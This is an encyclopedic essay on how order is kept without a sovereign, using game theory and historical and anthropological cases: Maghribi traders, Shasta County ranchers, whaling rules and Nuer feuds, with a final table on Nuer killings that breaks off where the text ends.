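# Order without a sovereign: private protection, feud, customary law and self-enforcing rules

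## What makes an arrangement hold when nobody can compel obedience?

Order without a sovereign means keeping violence, theft and fraud in check among people when nobody has final authority over them. Neighbours, feuding kin groups, litigants in medieval courts that had no police, pirate crews and the customers of mafias have all had to do this, and researchers have begun to ask whether AI agents could. Historians, anthropologists, economists and lawyers have separate literatures on the subject and sometimes use the same words to mean different things.

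A sovereign, here, is an enforcer strong enough to impose its rulings on everyone else in a territory or group. Anarchy is the absence of a sovereign, with or without disorder. People under anarchy can have a self-enforcing arrangement, a set of rules that each party keeps because breaking them would leave it worse off, given how the others would respond. Enforcement is second-party when the victim of a wrong or the victim's allies punish it, and third-party when people whom the wrong did not harm punish it. A sovereign's police are third-party enforcers, but so are villagers who stop trading with a known thief.

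### Hobbes's problem

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument that people without a common power over them will live in a state of war. He begins by arguing that people are roughly equal, because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Nobody is therefore safe, and everyone can hope to get what he wants. When two people want a thing they cannot share, they become enemies. Someone who plants a field must expect others to come in force for the crop, and perhaps for his life or liberty too. The most reasonable defence is what Hobbes calls anticipation, which means mastering others before they can master you.

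Hobbes names gain, safety and reputation as the causes of quarrel. Safety is the troubling one, because it gives even people without bad character a reason to attack. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than they need. Others would happily live "within modest bounds", but they will not last long if they only defend themselves while the conquerors grow stronger, so they attack too. The resulting war need not involve constant fighting. Hobbes compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. As long as people know that others are disposed to fight, they have little reason to farm, build or trade.

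Hobbes thinks promises alone do not get people out of the state of nature. Each person should give up the right to take everything, provided that the others do the same, but whoever goes first makes himself prey. In his view, promises bind people only through "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture".

Hobbes leaves slightly more room for order without a sovereign than his famous conclusion suggests. He expects the farmer to be attacked where the invader has nothing to fear beyond one man's "single power", so a farmer with dependable allies is in a different position. He also grants that kings, who have no common power over them, face each other armed like gladiators, yet their subjects don't suffer the misery he predicts for individuals. Order without a sovereign therefore depends on whether anything else can supply the evil consequence.

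### What repeated dealing can do

In the early 1970s a group of American economists restated Hobbes's problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham 2009) surveys this work. Winston Bush, Gordon Tullock and James Buchanan all expected people without a state to devote too many resources to preying on one another. Thomas Hogarty reached a similar view from the behaviour of brown rats, the plot of *Lord of the Flies* and a prison camp in the American Civil War. These examples are weak evidence about free adults who expect to go on living together.

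That expectation changes the players' incentives. Michael Taylor argued in 1976 that conditional cooperation can be stable when the long-run benefits of cooperating outweigh the short-run advantage of cheating. The table gives one player's payoff in each round of a small example that makes this condition exact.

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
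| **Cheat** | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, cheating wins: 5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0. Now let the same two people play round after round, and suppose that one cheat ends cooperation for good. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. It reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A player who stays honest gets 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A player who cheats now gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Honesty is at least as good when

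3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* ≥ 1/2.

A player who cheats gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. Cheating is not worthwhile if the future counts at least half as much as the present, but it is if the players will probably never meet again, as when Robinson Crusoe first encounters Friday.

This assumes that all cheating is detected, but often the victim cannot tell. A partner who reports a poor sale may have pocketed the difference, or the market may have been bad that week. If the victim notices only a quarter of the time, the gain from cheating is still 2, but the expected loss in later rounds is a quarter of what it was, so the required weight rises to 0.8. (With a chance *q* of detection, the condition is *w* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).) Two people with a weight of 0.7 would deal honestly in a village where all cheating is discovered but cheat each other in a port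 where little of it is. Anonymity has the same effect. If someone who cheats can return under a new name and is never recognised, *q* is zero, and no weight below 1 will keep him honest.

The victim must also be able to hurt the cheat. J. Patrick Gunning, another of the economists in Powell and Stringham's survey, imagined a pygmy and a giant, and argued that they could make no contract without a super-giant over them both, even if they expected to trade for ever. The example above supports him, at least for that pair. The breakdown of cooperation leaves the cheat there with 1 per round, but a giant can get more by taking things. If he can get 2 per round by force, the required weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If he can get 3, he loses nothing by the breakdown, and no amount of patience restrains him. The pygmy's remaining hope is to join with others in the same danger, as Hobbes mentioned.

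Punishment also hurts the punisher, whose own payoff falls from 3 to 1. Once both sides expect cheating, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate, so the threat is credible in a narrow sense. But both would be better off if they went back to cooperating, and a cheat who can count on forgiveness has little to fear. Placing a high weight on future payoffs doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Two patient people who each expect the other to cheat will both cheat in every round, and this pattern is as self-enforcing as cooperation.

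Patience can even make war the better choice. In *Anarchy*, the economist Stergios Skaperdas (2005) describes a case in which two states dispute 100 units of output in each of two periods, and each must spend 20 on arms because neither can trust the other to disarm. If they settle, each gets half the output, for a net 30 per period. If they fight, the war destroys 20 units and each side has an even chance of taking the rest, so each can expect a net 20 in the first period. On those figures, both should settle. But if war eliminates the loser, the winner gets all 100 units in the second period and no longer needs arms. Fighting then gives each side an expected second-period payoff of 50, against 30 from continued peace. If *w* is the weight a state gives to second-period payoffs relative to first-period ones, fighting is better when 20 + 50*w* exceeds 30 + 30*w*, which happens when *w* is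 above 1/2.

The threshold is the same as before, but the result is the opposite. A cheat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma always has to face the victim again, but an attacker in Skaperdas's example may get rid of his rival for good, and the more he cares about the future, the more reason he has to try. Repeated dealings therefore keep the peace only among parties who cannot expect to remove one another.

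Even when peace holds, the two states in the example spend 40 of every 100 units on weapons they do not use. Skaperdas also shows that a norm can reduce this spending without an enforcer. In his model, two equal sides who divide a prize of 100 strictly according to their relative arms each spend 25 on arms. If they instead follow a standard bargaining rule that gives less weight to arms, and war would destroy half the prize, each spends 12.5. They get equal shares in both cases. His model takes the rule of division as given, though, and he adds that such norms work only if the parties widely recognise them.

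### Why would a bystander punish?

A victim acting alone often cannot deter cheating because he does not meet the cheat often enough. Suppose *w* is 0.9 but each pair of traders meets only every tenth round. The weight on their next meeting is then 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. That is below 1/2, so the threat of losing one partner will not keep a trader honest. If everybody else shuns a cheat too, his losses begin in the next round, where the weight of 0.9 is more than enough to deter him. But shunning a useful trader over somebody else's quarrel seems to help the victim while hurting whoever does the shunning.

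The best-known account of how merchants got round this is *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, by the economic historian Avner Greif (1993). It studies the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh century who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean. Hundreds of their letters survive from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue's store of old papers. A merchant in Egypt who sent goods to an agent in Sicily could not see what prices they fetched, so the agent could easily lie about them. Greif argues that the traders formed a coalition in which an agent who cheated one member could expect to lose the business of all.

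Greif (2012) argues in *The Maghribi traders* that bystanders joined in the punishment out of self-interest. If everyone believes that nobody will hire a known cheat, the cheat has no good name left to protect. He is then more likely to cheat again than an agent who still has one, so a merchant looking after his own money will avoid him, which makes the belief true. The belief that only the victim will react is also self-fulfilling, because the cheat then keeps his reputation with everyone else, and they have no reason to drop him. The coalition Greif describes also did not count agents who cheated a cheat as cheats themselves, according to a passage from his earlier work that the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein (2019) quotes in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*. This rule meant that punishment could be profitable. One agent in Tunisia complained that after an accusation against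 him, people who owed him money conspired to keep it.

The reasoning depends on agents being easy to replace. A merchant who would lose a season's trade by dismissing a skilled agent may well keep him and watch him more closely.

Scholars have long disputed whether the coalition existed. In 2012 Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argued that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work. They hold that the traders used the courts to enforce agency agreements, and that reputation helped only within a looser network of trusted associates. Part of the dispute is over the meaning of single words. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzlement, wrote that his correspondents were ashamed to receive his letters. Edwards and Ogilvie thought the accusation had come up in a court of law. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*,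 refers to any hall where people gathered, and that Abūn's trouble was with his fellow traders rather than judges.

Greif also finds that at most six of the 745 documents in the main published collection of Geniza papers record a court dispute over trade. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the Geniza is a skewed sample, since papers for Muslim courts were in Arabic script and were less likely to end up in a synagogue's store. Greif points out that many Arabic legal papers did end up there, and that Jews still took most civil cases to Jewish courts.

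The count of lawsuits is inconclusive, because lawsuits would be rare if the courts were useless and also if they were so effective that few agents risked cheating. Greif accepts this, and his better evidence is that the Jewish courts could do little. They had no independent means of forcing a defendant to appear, and they charged no interest on late payment. One merchant waited about ten years before taking legal steps against a partner who had sent him neither accounts nor money.

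The historian Jessica Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, takes a position between the two. She finds that the merchant community did act as a group to enforce good conduct, but not in the way Greif proposed. She later concluded, in a passage Bernstein quotes, that there is no evidence that the community ever excluded a full merchant or had the power to do so. Greif has told Bernstein that his account never required a complete boycott. That seems right in theory, since an agent only needs to expect to lose more by cheating than he gains. But if a complete boycott isn't required, the coalition is harder to distinguish from the web of associates that his critics accept.

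Bernstein's own contribution is to argue, from about 200 letters, that the Maghribis did not need to be a close-knit group for private enforcement to work. Earlier scholars had associated private enforcement with such groups, whose members meet repeatedly, hear about one another's conduct and can all penalize the others in some way. In her account, traders within each port knew each other well, and a few links between ports could carry news of a serious breach to the people who needed it. She shows that reputation could have worked across such distances, though her evidence does not quite establish that it did.

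The letters are strong evidence that Maghribi traders with a bad reputation lost business, but they do not establish a community-wide boycott. The Maghribis also did not live under anarchy, since they used Jewish and Muslim courts for debts and estates, and Muslim rulers governed the ports they traded in. Their case is a good illustration of how third-party enforcement can benefit those who carry it out, but weaker evidence that it can replace a state.

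### Buying protection

People who cannot frighten off an attacker themselves, and whose neighbours will not help, can pay someone else to protect them. Private protection is defence against theft, fraud or violence, sold by someone other than a state. It is an unusual purchase because the seller can use the same tools, such as a guard's sword, to rob the customer.

Suppose that bandits would take 30 sacks of a farmer's harvest of 100, and that keeping them away costs a guard 10 sacks. If this were an ordinary service, the price would fall between 10 and 30, and competition would push it towards 10. But a guard who can beat the bandits can also do whatever they could have done, and the farmer has nobody to send against him, so he can demand 30, or 50. The farmer is then paying mainly so that the guard does not hurt him. This is extortion, which means taking payment by threatening to do the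 harm oneself.

Repeated dealing restrains the guard a little. A farmer who expects to lose everything will not sow, so a guard who cares about next year's harvest will leave him enough to make sowing worthwhile. The restraint comes from the guard's own interest, not from anything the farmer could do to him, so the two are in the position of Gunning's giant and pygmy.

Setting up a sovereign does not remove the difficulty, because Hobbes's common power is itself the strongest guard. Powell and Stringham quote Buchanan, who had earlier defended the state as a contract among its citizens, asking what could stop a state with its own interests from acting on them. Customers also cannot rely on competition among guards as they would among bakers, because rival guards can compete with weapons as well as prices. Skaperdas argues in *The political economy of organized crime* that more competition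 in the protection business lowers welfare.

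## How do neighbours settle disputes without going to law?

Most wrongs between neighbours are too small to justify hiring a guard or a lawyer, as when a cow breaks through a fence, eats some hay and tramples the vegetables. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, the law professor Robert Ellickson (1986) studied how people handle such damage in Shasta County, a largely rural part of northern California. The legal rule there depends on where the cow is. In closed range, the owner must pay for any damage his stray cattle do, however careful he was. In open range, which covers most of the countryside, he usually owes nothing, even if he was careless. The main exceptions are when the cattle break through a proper fence and when he deliberately drives them onto the land.

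The county's elected Board of Supervisors can switch an area from open to closed range. In 1973 it did so for 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain, which let Ellickson compare people on either side of a legal boundary. He held 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. The interviewees included 28 landowners: 11 cattle ranchers, 4 farmers and 13 owners of "ranchettes", small plots popular with retirees and people from the cities. The rest were mostly judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He looked for landowners with experience of stray cattle rather than choosing them at random, and he used no fixed questionnaire, but he checked what they told him against court files and aerial photographs. His interviews are therefore good evidence of how these neighbours dealt with trespass, but weak evidence of how often they took each step.

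### Coase's rancher and Shasta's ranchers

In a famous 1960 article, the economist Ronald Coase used a rancher and a farmer as his main example to argue that if bargaining costs nothing, the law on stray cattle makes no difference to how people use their land. Suppose the cattle would do $100 of damage a year and a fence would cost $60. If the rancher is liable, he builds the fence. If he isn't, the farmer pays him something between $60 and $100 to build it. The fence goes up in both cases, and the law affects only who pays.

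Ellickson found that the change in the law had indeed made no difference to fences or land use, but nobody was bargaining from a legal entitlement. The economist David Friedman points out in Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law* that Coase's argument implies the law should still change who pays whom, and it did not do that either. Ellickson's explanation is that people ignore the law because learning and enforcing it takes more time and money than a few mouthfuls of grass are worth, the reverse of what Coase's example assumes. Coase knew that real bargaining is costly, so this counts mainly against economists who took his example literally.

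The residents' knowledge of the law was patchy. Of the 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 knew which kind of range they lived in, though a recent fight over closing more range had probably taught many of them. Most thought cattlemen simply "have the rights" in open range and victims have them in closed range. None realised that a rancher who deliberately herded cattle across his neighbours' open land was breaking the law. Lawyers and insurance adjusters knew less in some ways. They tended to think liability in closed range depended on carelessness, and one adjuster believed the whole county was closed.

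### From a phone call to a lawsuit

Nearly everyone agreed that an owner is responsible for what his animals do, in open and closed range alike, and that a good neighbour puts up with minor damage. He telephones the owner, who is glad to learn where his valuable animal is. The owner fetches it, apologises and thanks him. Ranchers often fed a neighbour's stray for weeks or months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and did not ask for the money. Deer were eating the same grass anyway, and most people had animals of their own that might get out.

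When one neighbour's cattle do most of the straying, the other keeps a rough mental account of all their dealings, including water, fence repairs and work for the volunteer fire department, so a favour over water can cancel a debt over cattle. People tolerate small imbalances, and some prefer to be owed. Larry Brennan (Ellickson gives most residents pseudonyms) lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to the cattle of Frank Ellis, a big rancher. Ellis told Brennan to take some hay from his barn. Brennan refused, partly because he blamed himself for leaving the bales unfenced and partly because he thought he would have more influence over Ellis if Ellis owed him.

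If the debt keeps growing, the victim complains to the owner and then to everyone else. One resident deliberately spread word that a cattleman had been rude when collecting his strays, and got an apology. This brings in third-party enforcement, because people who were not harmed begin to think worse of the offender. Gossip works best on families who have ranched in the area for generations and plan to stay.

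The next step after gossip is second-party enforcement against the animals. A victim may drive them somewhere inconvenient for their owner, or threaten to kill them if they return. Six landowners readily told Ellickson that they had made such threats, and he learned of two people who had shot cattle, which is a crime in California. A rancher troubled by a bull told a law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate it. The official replied that he would have "deaf ears", and the rancher said he went ahead. People regarded such acts as justified if they followed a warning and did no more than get even.

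Ranchette owners also called county officials, who would find the animals' owner and ask him to remove them. Hardly anyone asked for money. An adjuster at the company that insured most of the ranchers could not remember any trespass claim by a rancher in twenty years. In most years nobody in the county filed a lawsuit over stray livestock.

One dispute did escalate to the authorities. Doug Heinz moved from southern California in 1978 to a 20-acre ranchette about a mile from Ellis's ranch. In 1979 Ellis's cattle got through or over Heinz's fence three or four times. Each time Heinz telephoned Ellis, who sent men to remove them. The men chased the cows until they were tired enough to coax out, but they damaged the fence and did not repair it. One snowy day they dropped hay for 200 cattle in Heinz's driveway, and the herd frightened his children. Heinz bought a shotgun and called the sheriff.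 Ellis told acquaintances that Heinz had also warned him he might find "dead cattle".

The next time cattle broke in, Heinz kept three of them for three months without telling Ellis. He gave them back when Ellis seemed to agree to pay for their feed, but Ellis then ignored the bill and called him "boy" when he brought it up. In January 1981 Heinz sued for $750. Eight days later Ellis sued him for $11,500, mostly in punitive damages, accusing him of shooting two cows and claiming for the weight the three captive animals had lost. They settled that December, with Ellis's insurer paying $300 plus $100 towards Heinz's legal fees.

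Meanwhile other ranchette owners had complained about Ellis to the county Cattlemen's Association, hoping he would care what fellow ranchers thought of him, but he did not. Heinz petitioned the Board of Supervisors to close the range and collected 42 signatures, but his opponents collected 146 and the Board turned him down in February 1982. By then both men were about to leave the neighbourhood, Heinz for a new house in the county seat and Ellis for another county, so neither had much to lose from spoiling future dealings. The neighbours had tried every sanction they had, but the cattle went only when Ellis's banks repossessed them. He had bought hundreds of cattle on credit, and beef prices had fallen.

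### Do close-knit groups find good rules?

Ellickson went on to hypothesise more generally that members of a close-knit group tend to develop norms that maximise their joint wealth in everyday matters. Such norms minimise the sum of two losses: the trouble of making deals and settling disputes, and the benefits missed when people pass up something that would have made them better off overall. Ellickson (1989) tests this hypothesis on the whaling industry in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*.

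Whalers were scattered across the sea, but they could still keep track of one another's conduct, as the members of a close-knit group must. They sailed from a handful of ports, and captains who met at sea would often spend hours on board one of the ships, exchanging news and letters. They also had reason to fight over whales. In the mid-nineteenth century a single whale could be worth more than $2,000, several times what an American family earned in a year, and one crew might harpoon a whale that another crew later killed. Ellickson identifies three kinds of rule for deciding who owned such a whale.

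| Rule | Who owned the whale | Where it applied | Why it suited the hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast-fish, loose-fish** | The crew with a line attached to it; if the line came off, anyone could take it | Greenland | Right whales are slow and fairly docile, so the line usually held |
| **Iron holds the whale** | The first crew to get a harpoon into it, as long as they kept up the pursuit | Many sperm-whale grounds | Sperm whales dive and fight, so lines often broke or crews had to cut them |
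| **Split ownership** | The first harpooner and the final taker, half each | Galápagos Islands | Sperm whales swim in schools, so the first ship could harpoon many and leave others to finish them off |

Whalers could easily see whether a line was attached, but whether a crew had "kept up the pursuit" was more open to argument. According to Ellickson, they accepted the vaguer rule only where the clear one would have failed to reward the crew that did the hardest work. They never adopted the simplest rule, that a whale belongs to whoever has hold of the carcass. That rule would have encouraged ships to wait nearby and drag off other crews' catches.

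All this is explanation after the fact, and a clever economist can find a purpose for almost any custom that has survived. Ellickson admits this danger. He also notes that whalers used one rule for a whole fishery even when it contained different species, which is awkward for the explanation.

Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012), in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, tried to test the idea in advance. They put 144 students into 24 groups of six and paid them a dollar for each circle they caught on a computer screen. If two students caught the same circle, each got 25 cents and the rest was lost, so a group did better if it could agree on who owned what. The students could chat between rounds. Some circles were easy to catch, like right whales, and others were fast and hard to hold, like sperm whales. Changing the type of circle produced different rules only if the groups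 also had members who were, in the experimenters' phrase, "civil minded". Students who spend 78 minutes together are a poor substitute for generations of whalers, but the result suggests that a group can fail to find a good rule even when it needs one.

The historian Robert Deal raises a more damaging problem, which is that the rules may not have existed in the form Ellickson describes. Ellickson relied heavily on court reports. Deal (2011), in *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, went back to the testimony in two of the American cases and found that the whalers had no settled rule. They usually compromised, guided by vague ideas of honourable conduct, and judges then wrote as if everyone at sea had agreed on a norm. Even off Greenland, where the fast-fish rule was best established, crews argued about when to follow it. Deal, in *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, describes an incident of 1812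 in which the *Resolution* was helping another ship, the *John*, to catch a whale when the *John*'s harpoon came loose. The *Resolution* then took the whale. Her crew said that it was theirs under the rule, while her captain, William Scoresby, thought that honour required giving it to the *John*. (His father was the *John*'s captain, which cannot have made the decision easier.)

Deal nevertheless accepts that whalers were a close-knit community who settled disputes to their mutual benefit. In a passage quoted on the legal review site Jotwell, he calls their standards "muddy" but remarkably good at preventing both violence and lawsuits. If he is right, the whalers are weak evidence that close-knit groups develop finely tuned rules, but still good evidence that people who keep meeting can settle expensive quarrels peacefully without them.

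The theory also doesn't explain how good norms would replace bad ones, which the economist Bryan Caplan (1992) considers the one weakness of Ellickson's 1991 book, *Order Without Law*. In his review in Reason, Friedman conjectures that a few people adopt a norm among themselves, such as honesty, and prosper, and that the norm spreads as others join or copy them. This could happen fast enough to explain how whalers adjusted to new prey. The conjecture also implies that a norm will not arise if it is useless until everybody follows it. Two captains can gain by agreeing on how to divide a whale, but they gain nothing by sparing young whales that a third captain will kill. Whalers had no norm against overhunting, and they hunted one species after another almost to extinction.

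Ellickson also suggests that New England whalers may have overhunted out of self-interest, catching as many whales as they could before competitors from Japan or the American South arrived. His hypothesis concerns only the wealth of the group's members, and he concedes that a norm can harm outsiders more than it enriches members.

Informal settlement may not serve all members of a community equally well. In *Beastly Neighbors*, a 1993 review of Ellickson's book, the anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson argues that the ranchers and ranchette owners of Shasta County were not equals. The ranchers had an effective lobby and old ties to one another and to county officials. Ranchette owners were mostly newcomers, and many had no cattle that could stray in return. Some may have put up with damage because a lawsuit would have cost too much, rather than out of neighbourliness. Population growth made matters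 worse, since informal norms are harder to maintain among strangers, as prisoners have found in crowded prisons.

Yngvesson also objects to the treatment of Ellis and Heinz as deviants, or "bad apples" in the residents' phrase. The worry is fair, because if anyone who defies the norms or goes to court no longer counts as part of the close-knit group, no dispute could count against the theory.

Inequality cannot fully explain the neighbours' restraint, though. About half of the landowners Ellickson quotes on why they would not sue had property in closed range, where the law favoured victims.

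### The state in the background

The whalers came closer to anarchy than the ranchers did. They hunted where no police could reach them, but they always went home to places with courts, and a captain who killed a rival over a whale could not count on escaping those courts. For more than a century there was no reported American court ruling on who owned a whale caught at sea. The five cases Ellickson found all arose in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan, nearly all over whales caught between 1852 and 1862, and in two of them both sides came from the same port. The American industry was starting to decline, and he suggests that captains who expected to leave it soon had less reason to keep on good terms.

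The state was much more involved in Shasta County. The political scientist John Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, objects that law had created most of what the neighbours were arguing about, including property boundaries, grazing leases and the county itself. He thinks Ellickson found order without lawyers rather than order without law. Officials also pressured difficult ranchers. Ellis built three miles of roadside fence only after a county supervisor threatened to support closing the range.

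Ellickson's theory allows for some of this. In passages Yngvesson quotes from the book, he says that a close-knit group always has "foundational rules" from outside, legal or otherwise, that secure its members' basic rights. The neighbours could be relaxed about hay partly because they did not have to defend their homes and lives by themselves. They retaliated against cattle, and anyone who went on to shoot people would have had to deal with the sheriff. Even the old ranching families, who prided themselves on solving their own problems, called in the authorities when somebody stole their cattle. The study therefore shows that neighbours can handle small wrongs without a sovereign's help, but not whether they could have contained serious violence.

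## How can the threat of a feud restrain violence?

In *The Nuer*, the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard (1940) described a cattle-herding people of about 200,000 on the upper Nile, in what is now South Sudan, who lived in tribes without governments or courts. They fought readily over a cow, water in the dry season or a dance ornament borrowed without asking, and nearly all senior men had scars from clubs or spears. He thought other people's fear of starting a feud was the main protection for a person's life and property.

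A feud is a cycle of retaliation between groups, limited by rules about whom they may attack and how they make peace. Among the Nuer, the groups were lineages, whose members trace their descent through men from a common ancestor. After a killing, the dead man's close kin in the male line could take revenge on the killer or his close kin in the male line. They could not attack the sons of the killer's aunts or of his mother's brother, who belonged to other lineages.

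Evans-Pritchard lived among the Nuer for about a year, after fear of the colonial government had made large fights less common. He attended talks over a killing only once, and in unusual circumstances. His account of how the Nuer settled feuds therefore relies heavily on what they told him.

### From a killing to a payment

A man who had killed someone hurried to the home of a leopard-skin chief, a ritual specialist who wore the skin across his shoulders. The killer could not eat or drink until the chief cut his arm to let out the dead man's blood. He also went there for safety, because nobody could shed blood in the chief's homestead. He stayed as a guest while the dead man's kin watched from time to time, ready to spear him if he left.

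The chief waited, often for some weeks, until the dead man's kin had held the mortuary ceremony and calmed down a little. He found out how many cattle the killer's family owned, then asked the kin to accept compensation, goods or money that end a claim to revenge. They refused, because agreeing at once would have been shameful. The chief kept arguing, and more distant relatives took his side. These relatives would get none of the cattle, so they did not have to make a show of reluctance.

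If the family still held out, the chief could threaten to curse them. Nuer told Evans-Pritchard that the chief would rub ashes on the back of an ox, warn the family that many of them would die seeking revenge, and raise his spear to kill the animal. One of them would then catch his arm and say that they would accept the cattle, but only to honour him.

The chief could not order anyone to do any of this. He had no armed followers or powerful kin, and he did not rule on who had been in the right. In many areas he came from outside the tribe's dominant clan, which made it easier for him to mediate between its branches. He also had little to gain. He received two animals but had to give one to a kinsman who helped him, and after feeding the killer for weeks he was often expected to contribute a cow to the compensation.

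Evans-Pritchard thought that the curse was largely a ritual, and that the family encouraged the chief to threaten them as strongly as he could so that they could give way without dishonour. This helps to explain how a mediator without power could help settle a feud. Both families might prefer a settlement in cattle to more deaths, but a family that seemed eager to settle would look weak, and others might think they could attack it with little risk of retaliation. By appearing to force the family to settle, the chief let it keep its reputation for revenge without having to take revenge.

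Among the Nuer, the compensation for a killing was in theory forty to fifty cattle. After the first twenty or so, the families held the ceremonies of atonement, and the killer's kin could move about with less fear. The rest could take years to arrive. Some of the cattle went to the dead man's relatives, and others paid for a wife who would bear children in his name. His kin told his ghost that they had accepted the cattle but would one day avenge him properly, and they prayed for the wife to have a son who would do it. Nuer said that a feud never ends, and the payment brought something closer to a truce. Close relatives on the two sides might refuse to eat together for a generation or two, and somebody knocking into the wrong man at a dance could start the fighting again.

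### Making the whole family liable

An attacker may be young, angry and without cattle, so a threat to take his property will not deter him much. His relatives have more to lose. Nuer brothers owned their herd jointly, and any of them might be killed in revenge for what one of them had done. Group liability gives relatives a reason to restrain each other, and they can often do this better than an outsider because they know who is likely to cause trouble and the troublemaker depends on their help.

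Evans-Pritchard describes several restraints that fit the idea that the threat of a feud limits violence. A man's kin would support him in a fight only if they thought he was in the right. Men of the same village fought each other with clubs, because a death from a spear could split the village. When whole villages were about to fight, older men tried to hold back the younger ones. He saw elders on both sides prevent one such fight, but doubted they could have if the young men had been keen to begin.

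Collective liability also makes it easier to find someone to punish. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a one-in-four chance of detection raised the required weight on the next round to 0.8. Suppose the victim can identify the culprit's lineage four times in five, though he often cannot tell which member was responsible. If the lineage passes the whole penalty on to the culprit, the required weight falls to about 0.56.

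That condition is hard to meet. In the Nuer procedure, the killer's family paid on his behalf and did not have to punish him. It is also unclear how closely avengers kept to the rules about whom they could attack. Okamura and Glickman disagree about this in *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer*. Glickman argued, based on where Nuer lived, that revenge might fall on people outside the killer's lineage, and Okamura replied that Evans-Pritchard had never treated descent as the only principle at work. Whom avengers attacked matters for deterrence because liability gives people a reason to restrain a killer only if they expect to suffer for what he does.

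In 1996 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin modeled relations between two groups as a game in which their members repeatedly meet in pairs. They described two ways the groups could keep the peace. Under the first, everyone expects a wrong by one person to set off a spiral of hostility between the groups, and fear of the spiral makes people behave. Under the second, which they call in-group policing, the victim's group ignores the wrong because it expects the culprit's own group to identify and punish him. Both arrangements are self-enforcing, which game theorists call being in equilibrium. They found examples that seemed to fit each.

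The spiral requires very little information, because the victim's group only has to know that someone from the other group did wrong, not who it was. Policing requires the culprit's group to hear about a wrong done to an outsider and work out which member did it. The outsiders must also trust that group to police its members, or they will take revenge themselves.

Suppose, with the same payoffs as before, that people meet someone from the other group in one round out of ten and someone from their own in the other nine. A man who cheats an outsider gains 2 immediately. If all cooperation between the groups then ends, he loses 2 in one of every ten later rounds, which deters him only if the weight he puts on the next round is at least 0.91. If his own people refuse to cooperate with him instead, he loses 2 in nine of every ten later rounds, and a weight of 0.53 is enough. Fear of a spiral therefore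 works best between groups that deal with each other often.

Mistakes also do much more damage under the spiral. If the two groups have a hundred dealings with each other in a round, and 1% of honest dealings look like cheating, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in any given round, so a spiral would soon end all cooperation between them. Under policing, a false alarm would lead a group to punish one of its own innocent members, which is unfair to him but does not start a war between the groups.

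Among the Nuer, revenge could fall on a killer's innocent relatives, as in a spiral, but the rules limited it to his close kin. Compensation made his family responsible for his actions, as policing does, but did not require them to punish him.

### Marrying the enemy

The anthropologist Max Gluckman's 1955 article "The Peace in the Feud" (Russian translation, *Мир в междоусобном противостоянии*, 2011) uses Evans-Pritchard's material to argue that feuds stay under control because a family that wants revenge may have to go on living beside the people it wants to kill. Custom, he argues, gives people several conflicting loyalties, so when they quarrel on behalf of one group, their ties to another hold them back.

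Some of these ties arose from the environment. Floods drove the Nuer to villages on higher ground in the rainy season. In the driest months they had to gather with their herds at the few places that still had water, and they might have to cross other groups' territory to get there. They also had little food to spare, so a household that lost its cattle or crops needed help from others.

Marriage also created ties between lineages. A man could not marry within his clan, a wider set of related lineages, or marry any relative he could trace within six generations, so the men of one lineage found wives in many of the families around them. A wife remained attached to her own family and could make life unpleasant for a husband who quarrelled with it. Her brother had duties towards her children, and Nuer feared a maternal uncle's curse, which they believed could ruin a young man's cattle, crops,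 fishing and hunting. So when a lineage considered revenge, some of its men might have wives or mothers from the other side and a strong interest in settling. Compensation for a killing was about forty cattle, the same as the customary gift to a bride's family, so one death could also leave the killer's family without the cattle for a marriage.

Nuer men often moved away from their male-line relatives, for example to live with a mother's brother. Gluckman reasons that a member of the killer's lineage might therefore be living among the avengers, where he would be easy to kill, and would urge his relatives to pay compensation. A member of the victim's lineage who lived among the killer's people would likewise want his relatives to accept it. This is plausible, but Gluckman says that the danger to the man living among avengers and its effect on his kin are his own suppositions, because Evans-Pritchard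 does not mention them.

Other parts of the argument have better support. Nuer told Evans-Pritchard that a feud was unlikely to develop between groups that had often intermarried. Families settled killings within a village quickly because they had to keep mixing and usually had relatives in common. They would tell the dead man's ghost that revenge was impossible, since nobody would be left alive if kinsmen and neighbours carried on the feud.

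But fights were also most common within villages and between neighbouring ones, where people had the most ties. Evans-Pritchard concluded that the more contact the members of a group had with one another, the more intense the opposition between its parts became. People who live close together have more reasons and more chances to quarrel. The ties Gluckman describes therefore seem to have done more to end feuds than to prevent fights. He does not expect them to end feuds between groups at opposite ends of a tribe, which could survive without each other's friendship and so could leave a killing unsettled.

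### Alliances that grow with the quarrel

The table summarises what Evans-Pritchard learned about killings at different distances. A Nuer tribe divided into large sections, then smaller ones, and finally groups of villages.

| Where the killer and victim lived | What usually followed |
|---|---|
| **The same village** | A quick settlement, often with one cow paid immediately; a man who killed his cousin owed only about twenty cattle |
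| **Neighbouring villages** | An early settlement, especially if the attacker's village had sent a sheep for sacrifice while the victim was still alive |
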